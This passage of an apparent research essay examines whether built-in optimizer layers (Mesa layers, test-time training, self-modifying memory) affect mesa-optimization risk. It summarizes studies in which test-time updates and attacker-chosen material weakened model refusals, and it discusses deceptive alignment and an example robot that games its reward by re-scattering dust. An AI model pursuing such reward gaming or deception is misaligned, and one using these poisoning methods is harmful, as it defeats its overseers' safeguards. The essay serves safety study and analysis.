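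This is consistent with the delta rule, since the Address block may well store an association between something like "the word in question" and "mango", but the formula alone wouldn't have led anyone to this role. Stronger evidence comes from Granite 4.0, an IBM model family that uses Mamba 2, whose updates follow from a dot-product loss instead of squared error. When Zeng and colleagues removed the Address block from a Granite model with a billion parameters, its accuracy on the task fell to 1%. Inserting the corresponding block from a small Qwen model, with linear maps to translate between the two networks, brought accuracy back up to 92%. Layers with different inner objectives can therefore play the same role, so a layer's objective isn't enough to identify its role.

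Larger models were harder to decipher. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, copying any single block did not redirect the answer, but copying five together did in 98% of cases. Removing all five still left accuracy at 100%, apparently because other parts of the network compensated. These results come from one artificial task in hybrid models. A network with only Mesa layers has no softmax attention to pass a query to, so it may distribute the computation differently.

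### Whether tools made for transformers still work

Most interpretability tools for transformers analyse activation vectors, which recurrent networks also have. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) cites earlier work that applied two such tools, the tuned lens and activation addition, to Mamba. The tuned lens estimates what a network would predict from its intermediate layers, and activation addition changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The paper also notes that interpretability research has so far led to few practical improvements in models of this kind.

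*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) tests the overlap more directly. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Nearly all the features from a Mamba model had a close match in Pythia, a transformer, and the paper concludes that methods such as circuit analysis and steering probably transfer well. But Pythia's dictionary was larger (32,768 features, compared with 12,288 for Mamba), which made matches more likely, and the paper acknowledges that it may overstate the similarity as a result.

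These tools work on the vectors that pass between layers and can leave the fast weights unexamined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists several questions about recurrent memory that work on transformers hasn't addressed, including how the memory stores and updates information, whether several features share the same space, and how to trace effects from one update to the next.

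*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) adapts sparse autoencoders to this memory. A standard feature is a vector, but Gated DeltaNet writes a matrix at each token, the product of a key and a value. Young's features are matrices of the same form, so one can replace a single write. Young tested this in three layers of the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, replacing a write with the matching feature disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did.

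Doing better than deletion is a modest standard, and in a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, the feature did so in only 48% of 600 tests, about what chance would give. When Young retrained the autoencoder with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of individual features reappeared. The features can stand in for some of the memory's contents, but they don't provide a stable way to describe it.

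### Editing the inner training set

Inspection would be more valuable if it also let us correct what a network has learned from its context. Alignment researchers discussed one way to do this after the 2023 paper. Suppose a technique could make a model less power-seeking by removing the influence of certain training examples. If the model also builds a training set internally, the technique might miss what the model learns from that set, but we might be able to edit the set directly. Others in the discussion doubted that built-in optimizers would give anyone much control over what the whole network ends up optimizing for.

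In a Mesa layer, the edit itself is simple. To delete a pair, we subtract its $v_i k_i^\top$ from $G$ and its $k_i k_i^\top$ from $H$, each multiplied by the factor the gates have applied to it. The layer then gives the same output as if that pair had never arrived. In the example, deleting the second pair changes the output from 1.4 to 1.0. To change a value but keep its key, we adjust only $G$. Raising the second value from 3 to 5 raises the output by the pair's weight times the change, $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, to 1.8.

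DeltaNet is less convenient because each write depends on what the table contained at the time. To remove a pair completely, an engineer has to replay the later updates without it. The same is true when the fast weights are themselves a neural network.

Deleting a pair from one layer doesn't remove the token's influence from other layers, which may already have copied information about it elsewhere. Removing the sentence from the input and running the network again would be more thorough. An internal edit makes sense mainly when we want a more selective change, such as preventing one head from learning from a passage that the rest of the network can still use. To make such a change, we would need to know what the head does.

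I found no attempt to change a trained model's behaviour by removing chosen key-value pairs from a Mesa layer. Abdulla and colleagues add and delete individual facts exactly, but they do so in an external memory attached to a language model with fixed weights. Their system keeps a separate record of every key and value, so it always has the information needed to delete a fact.

Young comes closer by editing a model's own fast weights. Erasing one feature's contribution at 150 positions where it was active typically lowered the probability of the most affected word by about 11%. He also tried to make the model produce chosen words by writing a calculated direction into the memory at three successive positions, with three times the usual strength. For 300 target words the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the word appeared in every continuation, up from a third. The edit never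 worked in the other 900 trials, so the overall success rate was 25%.

These experiments change which word the model predicts next, whereas the original suggestion was about tendencies such as power-seeking. Editing the inner training set could remove such a tendency only if the model had picked it up from the current text. A tendency produced by ordinary training would be in the trained weights and would remain even if someone deleted every pair in the inner training set.

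## Whether built-in optimization displaces learned optimization elsewhere in the network

Reading or editing a Mesa layer helps little against an optimizer that training has produced elsewhere in the network. A built-in optimizer would do more for safety if it made training less likely to produce one elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019, in two short passages on what they called hard-coded optimization.

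### The two passages

Designers could write the optimization algorithm themselves, such as the Monte Carlo tree search AlphaZero uses to explore moves, and leave the network to learn only the objective. The stronger the hard-coded optimizer, the less the network gains from learning its own, which could affect whether a mesa-optimizer arises.

The other passage assumes that the system will optimize something and discusses what its objective will be. With a hard-coded optimizer, the objective can be a separate component, which designers can write down or train directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest combining a model trained to predict the reward with a powerful hard-coded optimizer that uses those predictions.

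Their example of a lamp shows why direct training could help. An agent earns reward when a lamp is lit. Pressing a button always lights the lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. An agent that maximizes light and an agent that maximizes button presses both press the button as often as they can, so training that scores only their behaviour can't distinguish them. But a model trained to predict the reward from moment to moment would make errors if it credited the press itself, because the reward arrives ten seconds after each press.

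The second passage comes with the caveat that a learned model of the reward is still underdetermined outside its training data. In the lamp example, the model could learn that reward comes when the lamp is lit, or that it comes ten seconds after a press. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they predict different rewards if someone unplugs the lamp. Hard-coding therefore doesn't guarantee robust alignment by itself.

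This second argument applies poorly to the Mesa layer. A training signal directly corrects a reward model's predictions, but no such signal corrects a Mesa layer's keys and values, so the layer's targets emerge almost as indirectly as an ordinary mesa-objective would. That leaves the first argument, that the network will have less use for a learned optimizer.

### A toy model of the incentive

Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of when it pays to learn an optimizer. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The environment has $N$ different situations, and each needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend. Bits spent on tuning the network for particular situations have to be shared among all $N$ of them. Alternatively, training can spend $f(x)$ bits on giving the network an optimizer, which then contributes $x$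 bits in whatever situation comes up. The model assumes that training finds the $x$ that maximizes

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As $N$ grows, tuning is spread more thinly and a learned optimizer becomes more attractive. The paper presents this as a sketch with many questionable simplifications.

The paper doesn't put numbers into the formula or apply it to hard-coded optimization, so what follows is an extension of the paper's model.

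Let $f(x) = cx^2$ with $c = 1$, so that stronger optimizers get steadily harder to learn, and let $P = 10{,}000$ and $N = 100$. The best $x$ is $N/2c = 50$. Learning that optimizer takes 2,500 bits, and the other 7,500 provide 75 bits of tuning per situation. Adding the optimizer's own 50 bits gives a total of 125 per situation, compared with 100 without a learned optimizer.

Now suppose designers build in an optimizer worth 20 bits in every situation. This adds 20 to the formula for every value of $x$, so the same $x$ still maximizes it. The total rises to 145, but the network still learns an optimizer worth 50 bits.

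A built-in optimizer could also make other optimizers easier to learn. If $c$ falls by half, the best $x$ doubles to 100. There are some reasons to expect an effect in this direction. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. A built-in layer could supply some of what is needed. In an online discussion of the 2022 experiments on transformers, one commenter suggested that attention is already so close to a gradient step that a transformer doesn't have to learn optimization from scratch. A Mesa layer also does the work of a chain of ordinary layers, which frees the other layers for something else. All this is speculative, and the size of the effect is unknown.

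In the model, built-in optimization displaces learned optimization if there is a point beyond which the network needs no more optimization. Suppose 120 bits of optimization give perfect performance, and training settles on the weakest learned optimizer that brings the network to this total. With nothing built in, that optimizer provides 27.6 bits. With 20 bits built in, tuning supplies the other 100, so the network doesn't need to learn an optimizer.

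| Case | Learned optimization, $x$ | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 125 |
| 20 bits built in | 50 | 145 |
| Nothing built in, $c$ halved | 100 | 150 |
| 120 bits are enough, nothing built in | 27.6 | 120 |
| 120 bits are enough, 20 built in | 0 | 120 |

So displacement requires returns that diminish fairly sharply. If each further bit were worth only a little less than the last, $x$ would stay at 50, because that still gives the largest total. In the 120-bit case, extra bits are worth nothing, so a preference for simpler networks is enough to remove the learned optimizer. A separate penalty on learned optimization, such as one on slow computation, would allow some displacement with milder diminishing returns.

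Tic-tac-toe has a ceiling like this, since a player can't do better than perfect play. Next-token prediction also has a limit in principle, because text is partly unpredictable, but no language model is known to have reached it. Until one does, any improvement in prediction lowers the loss, and Hubinger and colleagues expect training to get as much performance as the network's capacity allows.

These cases add built-in and learned bits together, which is reasonable if the two optimizers do different work. If they do the same work, perhaps only the stronger one counts. A network with 20 built-in bits and no learned optimizer then has 120 bits in total. Learning a 20-bit optimizer would duplicate the built-in one and use up some tuning, which lowers the total to 116. A learned optimizer raises the total above 120 only if it has more than 27.6 bits, and the best one, at 50 bits, brings the total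 to 125. Gradient descent would have to make the network worse before making it better, so it would probably never reach that optimizer.

On this model, then, a built-in optimizer is most likely to displace a learned one that would do the same job.

### Fitting and planning are different jobs

The Mesa layer performs the same function as the learned optimizers it was modelled on. In 2023 experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, a network with one softmax layer and one Mesa layer predicted better than transformers with seven softmax layers on all three kinds of sequence tested. A network with a Mesa layer therefore has less need to learn its own least-squares solver.

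Even this doesn't quite demonstrate displacement, because the designers removed the other attention layers. To find out whether training would have left those layers idle, we would need to train a seven-layer network with one Mesa layer and look for gradient descent in the other six.

The original worry was about planning, though, and Hubinger and colleagues limited their argument to architectures that perform optimization "relevant for the task". Tree search is relevant to chess because choosing a good move requires looking at what could follow. Least-squares fitting is relevant to tasks where the context contains examples of a pattern.

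In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A Mesa layer could use the moves so far to fit a linear model of how the board changes. It couldn't choose the next push, because that requires comparing possible sequences of future pushes, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of values from tokens that have already arrived. Learning to plan would therefore help a network with Mesa layers about as much as one without them.

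A Mesa layer might even make planning easier to learn. A planner needs to predict what its actions would lead to. The sequences in the 2023 experiments came from simulated systems, and in the simplest of these a hidden matrix turned each state into the next, apart from some noise. The Mesa layer was designed to estimate that matrix from the context, which amounts to learning, within a single input, a simple model of how a small world changes. If later layers used such a model to compare possible actions, a planner would be easier to learn, as in the case where $c$ falls.

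Language models face another pressure to learn optimization, which built-in regression doesn't remove. Human writing is full of people pursuing plans, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require reasoning about optimization, because people often act as optimizers. A better linear fit to the preceding text is at most a partial substitute for understanding what people are trying to do. A network that learned to reason about optimization could reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself.

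### Agents that learned to plan at Sokoban

Training can produce planning in networks without a built-in planner. The best evidence comes from Sokoban agents that use DRC, an architecture Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A DRC network keeps an internal state laid out on the same grid as the puzzle and runs through its layers several times before each move. It learns from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

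Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside one of these agents. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the agent's activations to predict whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Their predictions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate with the extra computation.

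They also checked that the agent acts on these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They altered its activations so that squares on the short route carried the probe's signal for "never" and the start of the long route carried its signal for the correct direction. With this change in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random changes of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

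Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. Some channels of its internal state represent directions of movement. High activation at a square in the "right" channel means the agent plans to push a box right from there. Small sets of weights called kernels extend planned paths one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which travels back along a path and erases it so another can replace it. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other.

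When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5%. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by making the path-extending kernels 1.4 times stronger.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that in-context linear regression isn't agentic behaviour, and that their agent shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Whether the agent meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly we read the requirement for an explicit objective, but it is certainly much closer to the agent in the maze with the red doors than any Mesa layer is. Its objective also differs slightly from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the values in the agent's path channels don't depend on a path's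 length. The agent usually prefers short paths anyway, because the two ends of a short path meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two paths. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but inner alignment is about this kind of gap between reward and learned objective.

A built-in planner does not always outperform a learned one. Bush and colleagues cite a comparison in which DRC agents beat MuZero, which has a built-in tree search, at Sokoban. This somewhat weakens the hard-coding argument, even for optimizers that do the right job, because the argument depends on the built-in optimizer being strong.

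The architecture probably made planning easier to learn, since its state has the same layout as the puzzle and it can compute for longer before acting. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network, and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. All of these agents learned without a built-in optimizer, so the results don't show whether having one would have prevented learned planning. A direct test would train matched Sokoban agents with and without Mesa layers and compare their plans using the same probes and interventions. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

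### Look-ahead in a network trained beside a search

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero comes closer to a test because it combines a neural network with a hand-written planner, Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero does the same, and this search is the example in the first passage on hard-coded optimization. If the search removed the need for anything similar inside the network, we might expect the network to contain only quick rules of thumb.

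Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network with search switched off. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. A probe on the network's activations predicted the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy.

The network uses this information. Jenner and colleagues replaced its activations on one square of the board with activations from a slightly altered position. When they did this in a middle layer, on the square where the player's second move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell sharply, typically by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the square that differed in the altered position and the square where the first move lands, the average effect for the most sensitive other square was equivalent to a drop from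 50% to about 37%.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one line of play. How it does so varies greatly between positions. The network therefore learned to look ahead even though its designers had supplied a search algorithm. These results don't establish that it runs a full search, which would mean generating alternatives and choosing among them by their outcomes.

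The training method suggests why. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's network learns to predict how often the tree search visits each possible move. The network has to guess the result of a long search in a single pass, and looking ahead helps with that. Training on the hard-coded optimizer's results therefore encouraged the network to learn something similar.

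The Leela case carries over to Mesa layers only to a limited extent, because Leela's search sits outside the network and doesn't help it match its training targets. A Mesa layer is inside the network and contributes directly to its predictions, so it might displace more learned optimization. We also can't tell whether the search made Leela's learned look-ahead stronger or weaker, because there is no comparison network that learned chess equally well without a search.

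### From one layer to the whole network

A defender of built-in optimizers could drop the argument about incentives and argue instead that such optimizers may leave no room in the network for a dangerous objective. If every attention layer is a Mesa layer, we know each layer's inner objective, and none of these objectives is about the world outside the text.

But a Mesa layer rules out very little, because it comes close to rescaled linear attention when the regularizer is large. In the running example, with keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 4, and query 3, a regularizer of 1,000 gives an output of about 0.03. If later weights multiply this by 1,000, the result is 29.9, almost the same as the 30 that linear attention gives with a step size of 1. Training sets both the regularizer and those later weights, so it can remove most of the effect of the least-squares fitting wherever that helps.

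In the 2023 experiments, stacks of linear attention layers carried out optimization algorithms that no single layer performs, so stacks of Mesa layers can do the same. The feed-forward layers between them are as unconstrained as those of any transformer.

Some architectures exclude mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that learns the correct output for each input separately, like a lookup table. Such a model can never be a mesa-optimizer because it can't compute very much. A Mesa layer, however, extends what a network can compute, and Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers to become more likely as the range of algorithms available to training grows.

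The Sokoban agent plans by applying many kernels repeatedly to the same grid. One of these kernels only passes activation from a square to its neighbour. Someone who knew the formula for every kernel, but had never seen them work together, would have no reason to suspect that the agent plans. A network of Mesa layers could likewise plan, or pursue some goal, by combining layers that each only fit a linear model.

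Even an optimizer that works perfectly may not determine the network's output. Sandmann and colleagues looked at what Leela's network would play if its later layers made no further changes. In many puzzles, it would have played the winning move if stopped at an intermediate layer, but it ended up playing a different one. They collected 8,648 such cases, using the same selection rules that gave 23,601 solved puzzles. The look-ahead still worked in these cases, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the activations away from this preference for safety, the network played the winning move in 71.7% of the cases.

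Training produced both the look-ahead and the preference that overrode it. The layers after a Mesa layer could likewise leave its output unused or counteract it.

### What alignment researchers made of the Mesa layer

When the Mesa layer appeared in 2023, people on alignment forums disagreed whether it was good news. One commenter joked that the field had built what a cautionary tale warned against. Another argued that adding an inner optimizer deliberately, instead of letting one form from the data, would probably prevent the feared failure, in which a model turns against its users. A third thought it better to understand mesa-optimization and be able to engineer it than to have it emerge mysteriously.

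The sceptics doubted that the layers would give much control over what the whole network optimizes for. The reply was that nobody can currently characterize a whole system's ultimate goal, so the layers shouldn't have to do that alone. They could still be useful combined with better theory and repeated experiments.

The reply is a fair defence of the research, but it gives up the stronger claim that deliberate design prevents the failure. That claim holds only if the designed optimizer replaces the one people fear, and the Mesa layer does a different job. The optimistic view is most plausible for learned in-context regression, which the layer was designed to replace. But people never expected an optimizer that only fits a linear model to the context to act against their interests.

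## Whether the layers add learners with unintended objectives

Even if the layers leave the original problem untouched, they could add a new one. A network with Mesa layers contains dozens of small learners that keep working after deployment. The worry about them goes roughly like this:

- The layer learns after training has ended, from text that nobody has checked.
- Training chose the targets that the layer learns to predict.
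- What the layer learns may persist and affect later behaviour.
- The layer may therefore come to pursue something nobody intended.

All these layers are designed to learn after training. Training also determines the targets in all of them except end-to-end test-time training. Persistence varies a lot between designs. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true, because a learner with the wrong targets may just make wrong predictions. To pursue an objective, a system has to choose its outputs for their results. The argument therefore also needs the premise that what the layer learns could represent an outcome in the world and steer the network towards it.

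Learning after deployment complicates safety testing because a network's fast weights take different values on a user's text than on the texts developers tested. The same is true to some extent of an ordinary transformer, whose activations depend on what it has read.

### A learner that builds false pairs

The clearest documented case of an inner learner solving the wrong problem comes from the 2023 experiments. Von Oswald and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer with seven attention layers on sequences from simulated systems, in which each element follows from the one before. They then fixed the weights and gave the model a different kind of task, predicting the answer to a new input from a sequence of earlier inputs, each followed by its answer.

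The model had learned in training to pair every element with the next one. It therefore correctly paired each input with its answer, but it also paired each answer with the next input. A list of $n$ examples contains $n$ correct pairs and $n-1$ of these extra pairs, which are meaningless because the inputs were drawn at random.

The running example shows how much this can distort the output. Its sequence is 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, and the right answer is 6. A Mesa layer that received every neighbouring pair would fit 1 to 2, 2 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 3, although the second and fourth pairs are spurious. The running sums are $G = 2 + 4 + 8 + 12 = 26$ and $H = 1 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 25$. With a regularizer of 1, the fast weight is $26/26 = 1$. This solves the layer's regression problem exactly, but the output is 3.0, compared with 5.0 when the layer received only the true pairs.

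A few false pairs can make predictions worse than having no data. Suppose the hidden rule is to flip the sign, and the sequence begins 1, −1, −2. The true pair maps 1 to −1, and the false pair maps −1 to −2. The fitted weight is $1/3$, so the prediction for −2 is about −0.67, but the right answer is 2. A layer that had learned nothing would output 0, which is closer to 2.

Von Oswald and colleagues saw this in their transformer, whose error rose before it fell. Other researchers had noticed this pattern, known as early ascent, in large language models. To check the cause, they ran ordinary least squares on the same mixture of true and false pairs and got a similar curve. As a partial remedy, they put a separator token between the examples and tuned only that token, which improved the predictions considerably. A tuned prefix at the start of the sequence seemed to help further with the first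 few examples.

This is misgeneralization of an inner objective. In training, every neighbouring pair carried information about the hidden rule, so fitting all of them was correct. On the new task it wasn't, much as "reach something red" stopped matching "reach a door" when the doors were blue. The model still did regression well, but on the wrong data, and such retained competence is typical of pseudo-alignment.

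The inner objective of the transformer with the false pairs only ranks linear maps by how well they fit the pairs it has been given. It has no way to count a change in the world as an improvement, so the transformer doesn't try to get text that would be easier to fit. The mistake leads to bad predictions, which improve as more examples arrive. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, describe a cleaning robot with a goal about the world. It has learned to value the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, which keeps the floor clean in training. If it later gets the chance to scatter the dust again, it does so in order to sweep more.

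The inner learner in this experiment emerged in a transformer without Mesa layers. But the least-squares control does essentially the same calculation as a Mesa layer, so a Mesa layer that received these pairs would make the same mistake.

### How much freedom the inner learner has

The missing premise becomes more plausible as the inner learner gets more freedom. The table lists the designs from least to most freedom and adds self-modifying memory, which changes its own learning rule as it processes input, and in-context reinforcement learning, which is in-context learning from rewards.

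| Design | What it searches over | Who sets the objective | How long its state lasts | Could it represent an outcome in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fast weights | Matrices | The designer sets the loss, training sets the keys and values | One text | Only as a prediction |
| Neural fast weights | Weights of a small network | The same, and training may set the starting weights | One text | Only as a prediction, but possibly a more complex one |
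| End-to-end test-time training | Weights in a quarter of the network | The designer | One text | As far as the whole network can |
| Self-modifying memory | The memory's contents and its learning rule | The designer sets the form, training the starting point, and the text changes the targets | One text, or longer if combined with slower memories | Possibly, but its training doesn't call for it |
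| In-context reinforcement learning | Ways of acting | Whoever supplies the reward, but training determines how the network uses it | Several attempts at a task | Yes |

Hubinger and colleagues trace much of the inner alignment problem to unidentifiability, meaning that training data usually fit many different objectives, most of which go wrong on new data. The Mesa layer's inner problem has no such ambiguity, because the layer fits its linear fast weights to a loss with a single minimum. The ambiguity is all in the trained projections that produce the keys and values. These stay fixed after training, so developers can at least study them before release.

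As in the Sokoban case, a matrix can store a prediction about the world but can't compare possible futures.

**Neural fast weights.** A small neural network can fit the same key-value pairs in many ways. Suppose the context pairs both 1 and −1 with the value 1. A model that always returns 1 fits both pairs exactly, and so do models that return the absolute value or the square of the input. For a query of 3, these models return 1, 3 and 9. Which one the layer ends up near depends on its starting weights, the order of the tokens and the number of gradient steps, so the inner learner now has its own unidentifiability problem.

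Training affects the outcome through the starting weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out that Titans, Atlas and other test-time-training layers learn these weights in training, but most layers with linear memories don't.

In principle, a neural network can represent much more than a matrix can, including a search procedure if it is large enough. But the inner models in these layers are tiny, and they are trained for only a few gradient steps to predict some vectors. The failures seen so far are mundane. For example, Liu and colleagues got worse predictions when they used extra inner steps.

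### Updating weights that hold trained behaviour

End-to-end test-time training has no unintended targets, but its updates can have unintended side effects, because the inner loss (next-token loss on the user's text) doesn't measure everything the network learned in training. For example, chat models get extra training to refuse dangerous requests, and an update that improves predictions on the current text could weaken those refusals without raising the inner loss.

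The risk that a text will overwrite a network's trained behaviour depends on where that behaviour is stored. In a Mesa or DeltaNet layer, the fast weights start at zero, so whatever the network learned about refusing is in the trained weights, which don't change as it reads. A hostile text may still get around the refusals, as it can in any language model, but it can't overwrite them. End-to-end test-time training changes some of the network's original feed-forward weights during reading, although the fixed layers beside them give some protection.

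Two studies from 2026 measured how a model's updates to itself on its input affect its refusals. In both, researchers added the updates to ordinary chat models. Most of the updates changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, let models take a few gradient steps on each request before answering it, then reset the weights. They used 50 harmful requests and counted a request as a failure if at least one of ten answers was harmful. With updates on the plain request alone, the average failure rate rose from 4% to 17%, and the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 2% to 38%. The rates for the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, hardly changed. When an attacker could also choose other material for the updates, average failure rates went above 90%, and the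 large models were vulnerable too.

The effect of the plain updates was erratic. The failure rate of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters rose from 0% to 16% after one step, but was back at 2%, or one of 50 requests, after five. Antonelli and colleagues also found that heavily updated models sometimes produced garbage that an automatic judge misclassified as harmful answers. Uncorrected, this would have inflated the failure rates by up to 13 percentage points.

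In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that updated an adapter after each user message, kept it for the following turns and discarded it when the conversation ended. They ran the same hostile messages through each model with updates on and off, using 100 conversations per model, and measured how often the model complied with a harmful final request. Updates raised the compliance rate by an average of 13 percentage points when the model gave one answer, and by about 22 points when it gave ten and any of them could count. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ten-answer rate rose from 20% to 51%.

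Feng and colleagues then kept the conversations the same but updated the adapter on other text: ordinary instructions, harmless questions on the same topic, or harmful messages on a different topic. Each removed most of the increase, so the damage depended mainly on what the model learned from and much less on the learning itself.

Despite the apparent conflict, this result is compatible with the conclusion of Antonelli and colleagues that test-time updates alone are enough to erode refusals. This is because the "plain" requests in their experiment were harmful, and their models were also learning from text close to what they were supposed to refuse.

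As a safeguard, Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector that checks whether an update has made the model better at predicting a private set of harmful text. Feng and colleagues found that a detector of this kind missed every successful attack on the model they tested it on. Screening the user's messages with a separate safety model worked much better, flagging every hostile conversation before its final request.

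In both studies, the inner learner got better at predicting its input, as its loss was designed to make it do. Neither study shows a model acquiring a goal. The harmful intention came from the attacker, and the updates made the model easier to misuse. This is still a safety problem, even though the designer fully specified the inner objective.

It's unclear how far this carries over to layers with built-in optimizers. Nobody seems to have measured refusals or deliberate poisoning in networks with Mesa layers, Titans or end-to-end test-time training. The chat models in the two studies had never been trained to handle updates, whereas end-to-end test-time training prepares a network for them. In principle, developers could make refusals part of that preparation by testing the network after its inner updates and training it to refuse then too. The studies also don't cover slow drift, since no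 update lasted beyond a single conversation.

### Memory that outlasts the text

Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to make mesa-optimization more likely. A network that has to finish its computation in a single pass has little time to search, but one that can save intermediate results can spread a search over many steps. The Sokoban agent works this way, keeping its plans in its internal state from one step to the next. Fast weights can also store information between steps, so by this argument they add to the risk even if the layer's own objective is harmless.

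In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues also considered a network that could keep its state across episodes (separate runs of a task), an architecture they called "completely hypothetical". Most of the layers in use still don't keep state across episodes. Behrouz and colleagues note that a test-time-training layer loses what it learned from a context when that context is gone.

They want to change this. In *Nested Learning* they compare current language models to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but can't form new lasting memories. Their remedy is a "continuum memory system", a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. Block $\ell$ has its own interval of $C_\ell$ tokens. Whenever an interval ends, the block adds up the gradients from that stretch of text and changes its weights $\theta^{(\ell)}$:

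$$\theta^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \theta^{(\ell)} - \sum_{i=t-C_\ell+1}^{t} \eta_i\, \nabla L(\theta^{(\ell)}; x_i).$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the task itself, which for a language model is next-token prediction, and $\eta_i$ is the step size. Blocks with shorter intervals adapt and forget faster. An ordinary transformer is the special case with one block that never updates after training.

How long memory lasts depends on the version. In the fully nested one, each block returns to a learned starting value when its context ends, so its memory is long but not permanent. But Behrouz and colleagues' broader aim is a model without separate training and test phases, and they test their design on tasks such as learning a new language from its input. Memory across episodes is therefore no longer completely hypothetical, though it is still limited to research models. *HOPE*, the documentation for an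 unofficial reproduction with 30.6 million parameters, reports that no official code or weights exist. The reproduction's slowest block updates every four chunks of 512 tokens, or about every 2,000 tokens.

Behrouz and colleagues argue that one benefit of this design is that when one block forgets something, another may still have it, so the network can partly recover the lost knowledge. The same should be true of things people want the network to forget. Resetting the fast blocks after a hostile conversation might leave traces of it in the slow ones.

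A longer memory matters more if it makes deceptive alignment easier. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The model has an objective that extends across updates to its parameters.
- It has some model of the objective that training selects for.
- It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

Persistent memory could help a network model its training objective, because the network could retain what it has read about its own training. If continual learning means that updates never stop, a model has less reason to expect the threat of modification to end. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that a capable model might still expect to find a way to end it.

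An objective that extends across updates is the hardest of the three to get from these designs. Hubinger and colleagues think training would most plausibly encourage one if an agent's actions had lasting consequences from one episode to the next. In ordinary language-model training, the text is fixed in advance, so the network's predictions can't affect what its fast weights learn from next. After deployment they can, because a network with end-to-end test-time training also takes gradient steps on text that it wrote. If developers trained such a network by reward on long tasks, its outputs would shape its later weights, and those weights would affect its reward. Training could then favour outputs for their effect on later updates. This is speculation, but combining reward on long tasks with updates on the network's own text deserves more caution than either does alone.

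### Memories that change their own learning rule

Hope, the architecture that Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* presents as a proof of concept, combines the continuum memory with a version of Titans that modifies itself. Unlike the layers discussed so far, this version also changes the matrices that produce keys and values while the network processes text. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the design to images, describes five connected memories that together store content, produce the keys and values, and control the learning rate and how much the layer retains. The layer therefore changes both what it has stored and how it learns as it processes the text.

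The layer's targets therefore depend on everything it has processed, including text that changed how it produces targets, and no longer come directly from trained projections.

A hypothetical example shows why this could be a problem. Suppose a memory's target is always 10% larger than its current answer, and each update moves the answer halfway to the target. The answer then grows by 5% per update, and after 50 updates it is more than eleven times its original size. Yet it is never more than 10% short of its target, so anyone who tracked only the inner error, as a percentage, would see nothing wrong. If the target were fixed, the same updates would bring the answer steadily closer to it.

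*VisionHOPE* reports that the unconstrained self-modifying update hindered stability in vision models, and adds a scheme to control the step size. This is a numerical failure, and an unstable network is more likely to be useless than dangerous. Still, developers who inspected the trained weights before release would learn less about a self-modifying layer than about a Mesa layer, because the weights fix only the self-modifying layer's starting point.

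Letting a memory rewrite its own learning rule doesn't by itself give it a goal. The base objective still rewards good predictions, and it doesn't favor representing outcomes in the world any more than it would if the rule were fixed. However, the designer can no longer guarantee what the memory is fitting by the end of a long text.

### Learners driven by reward

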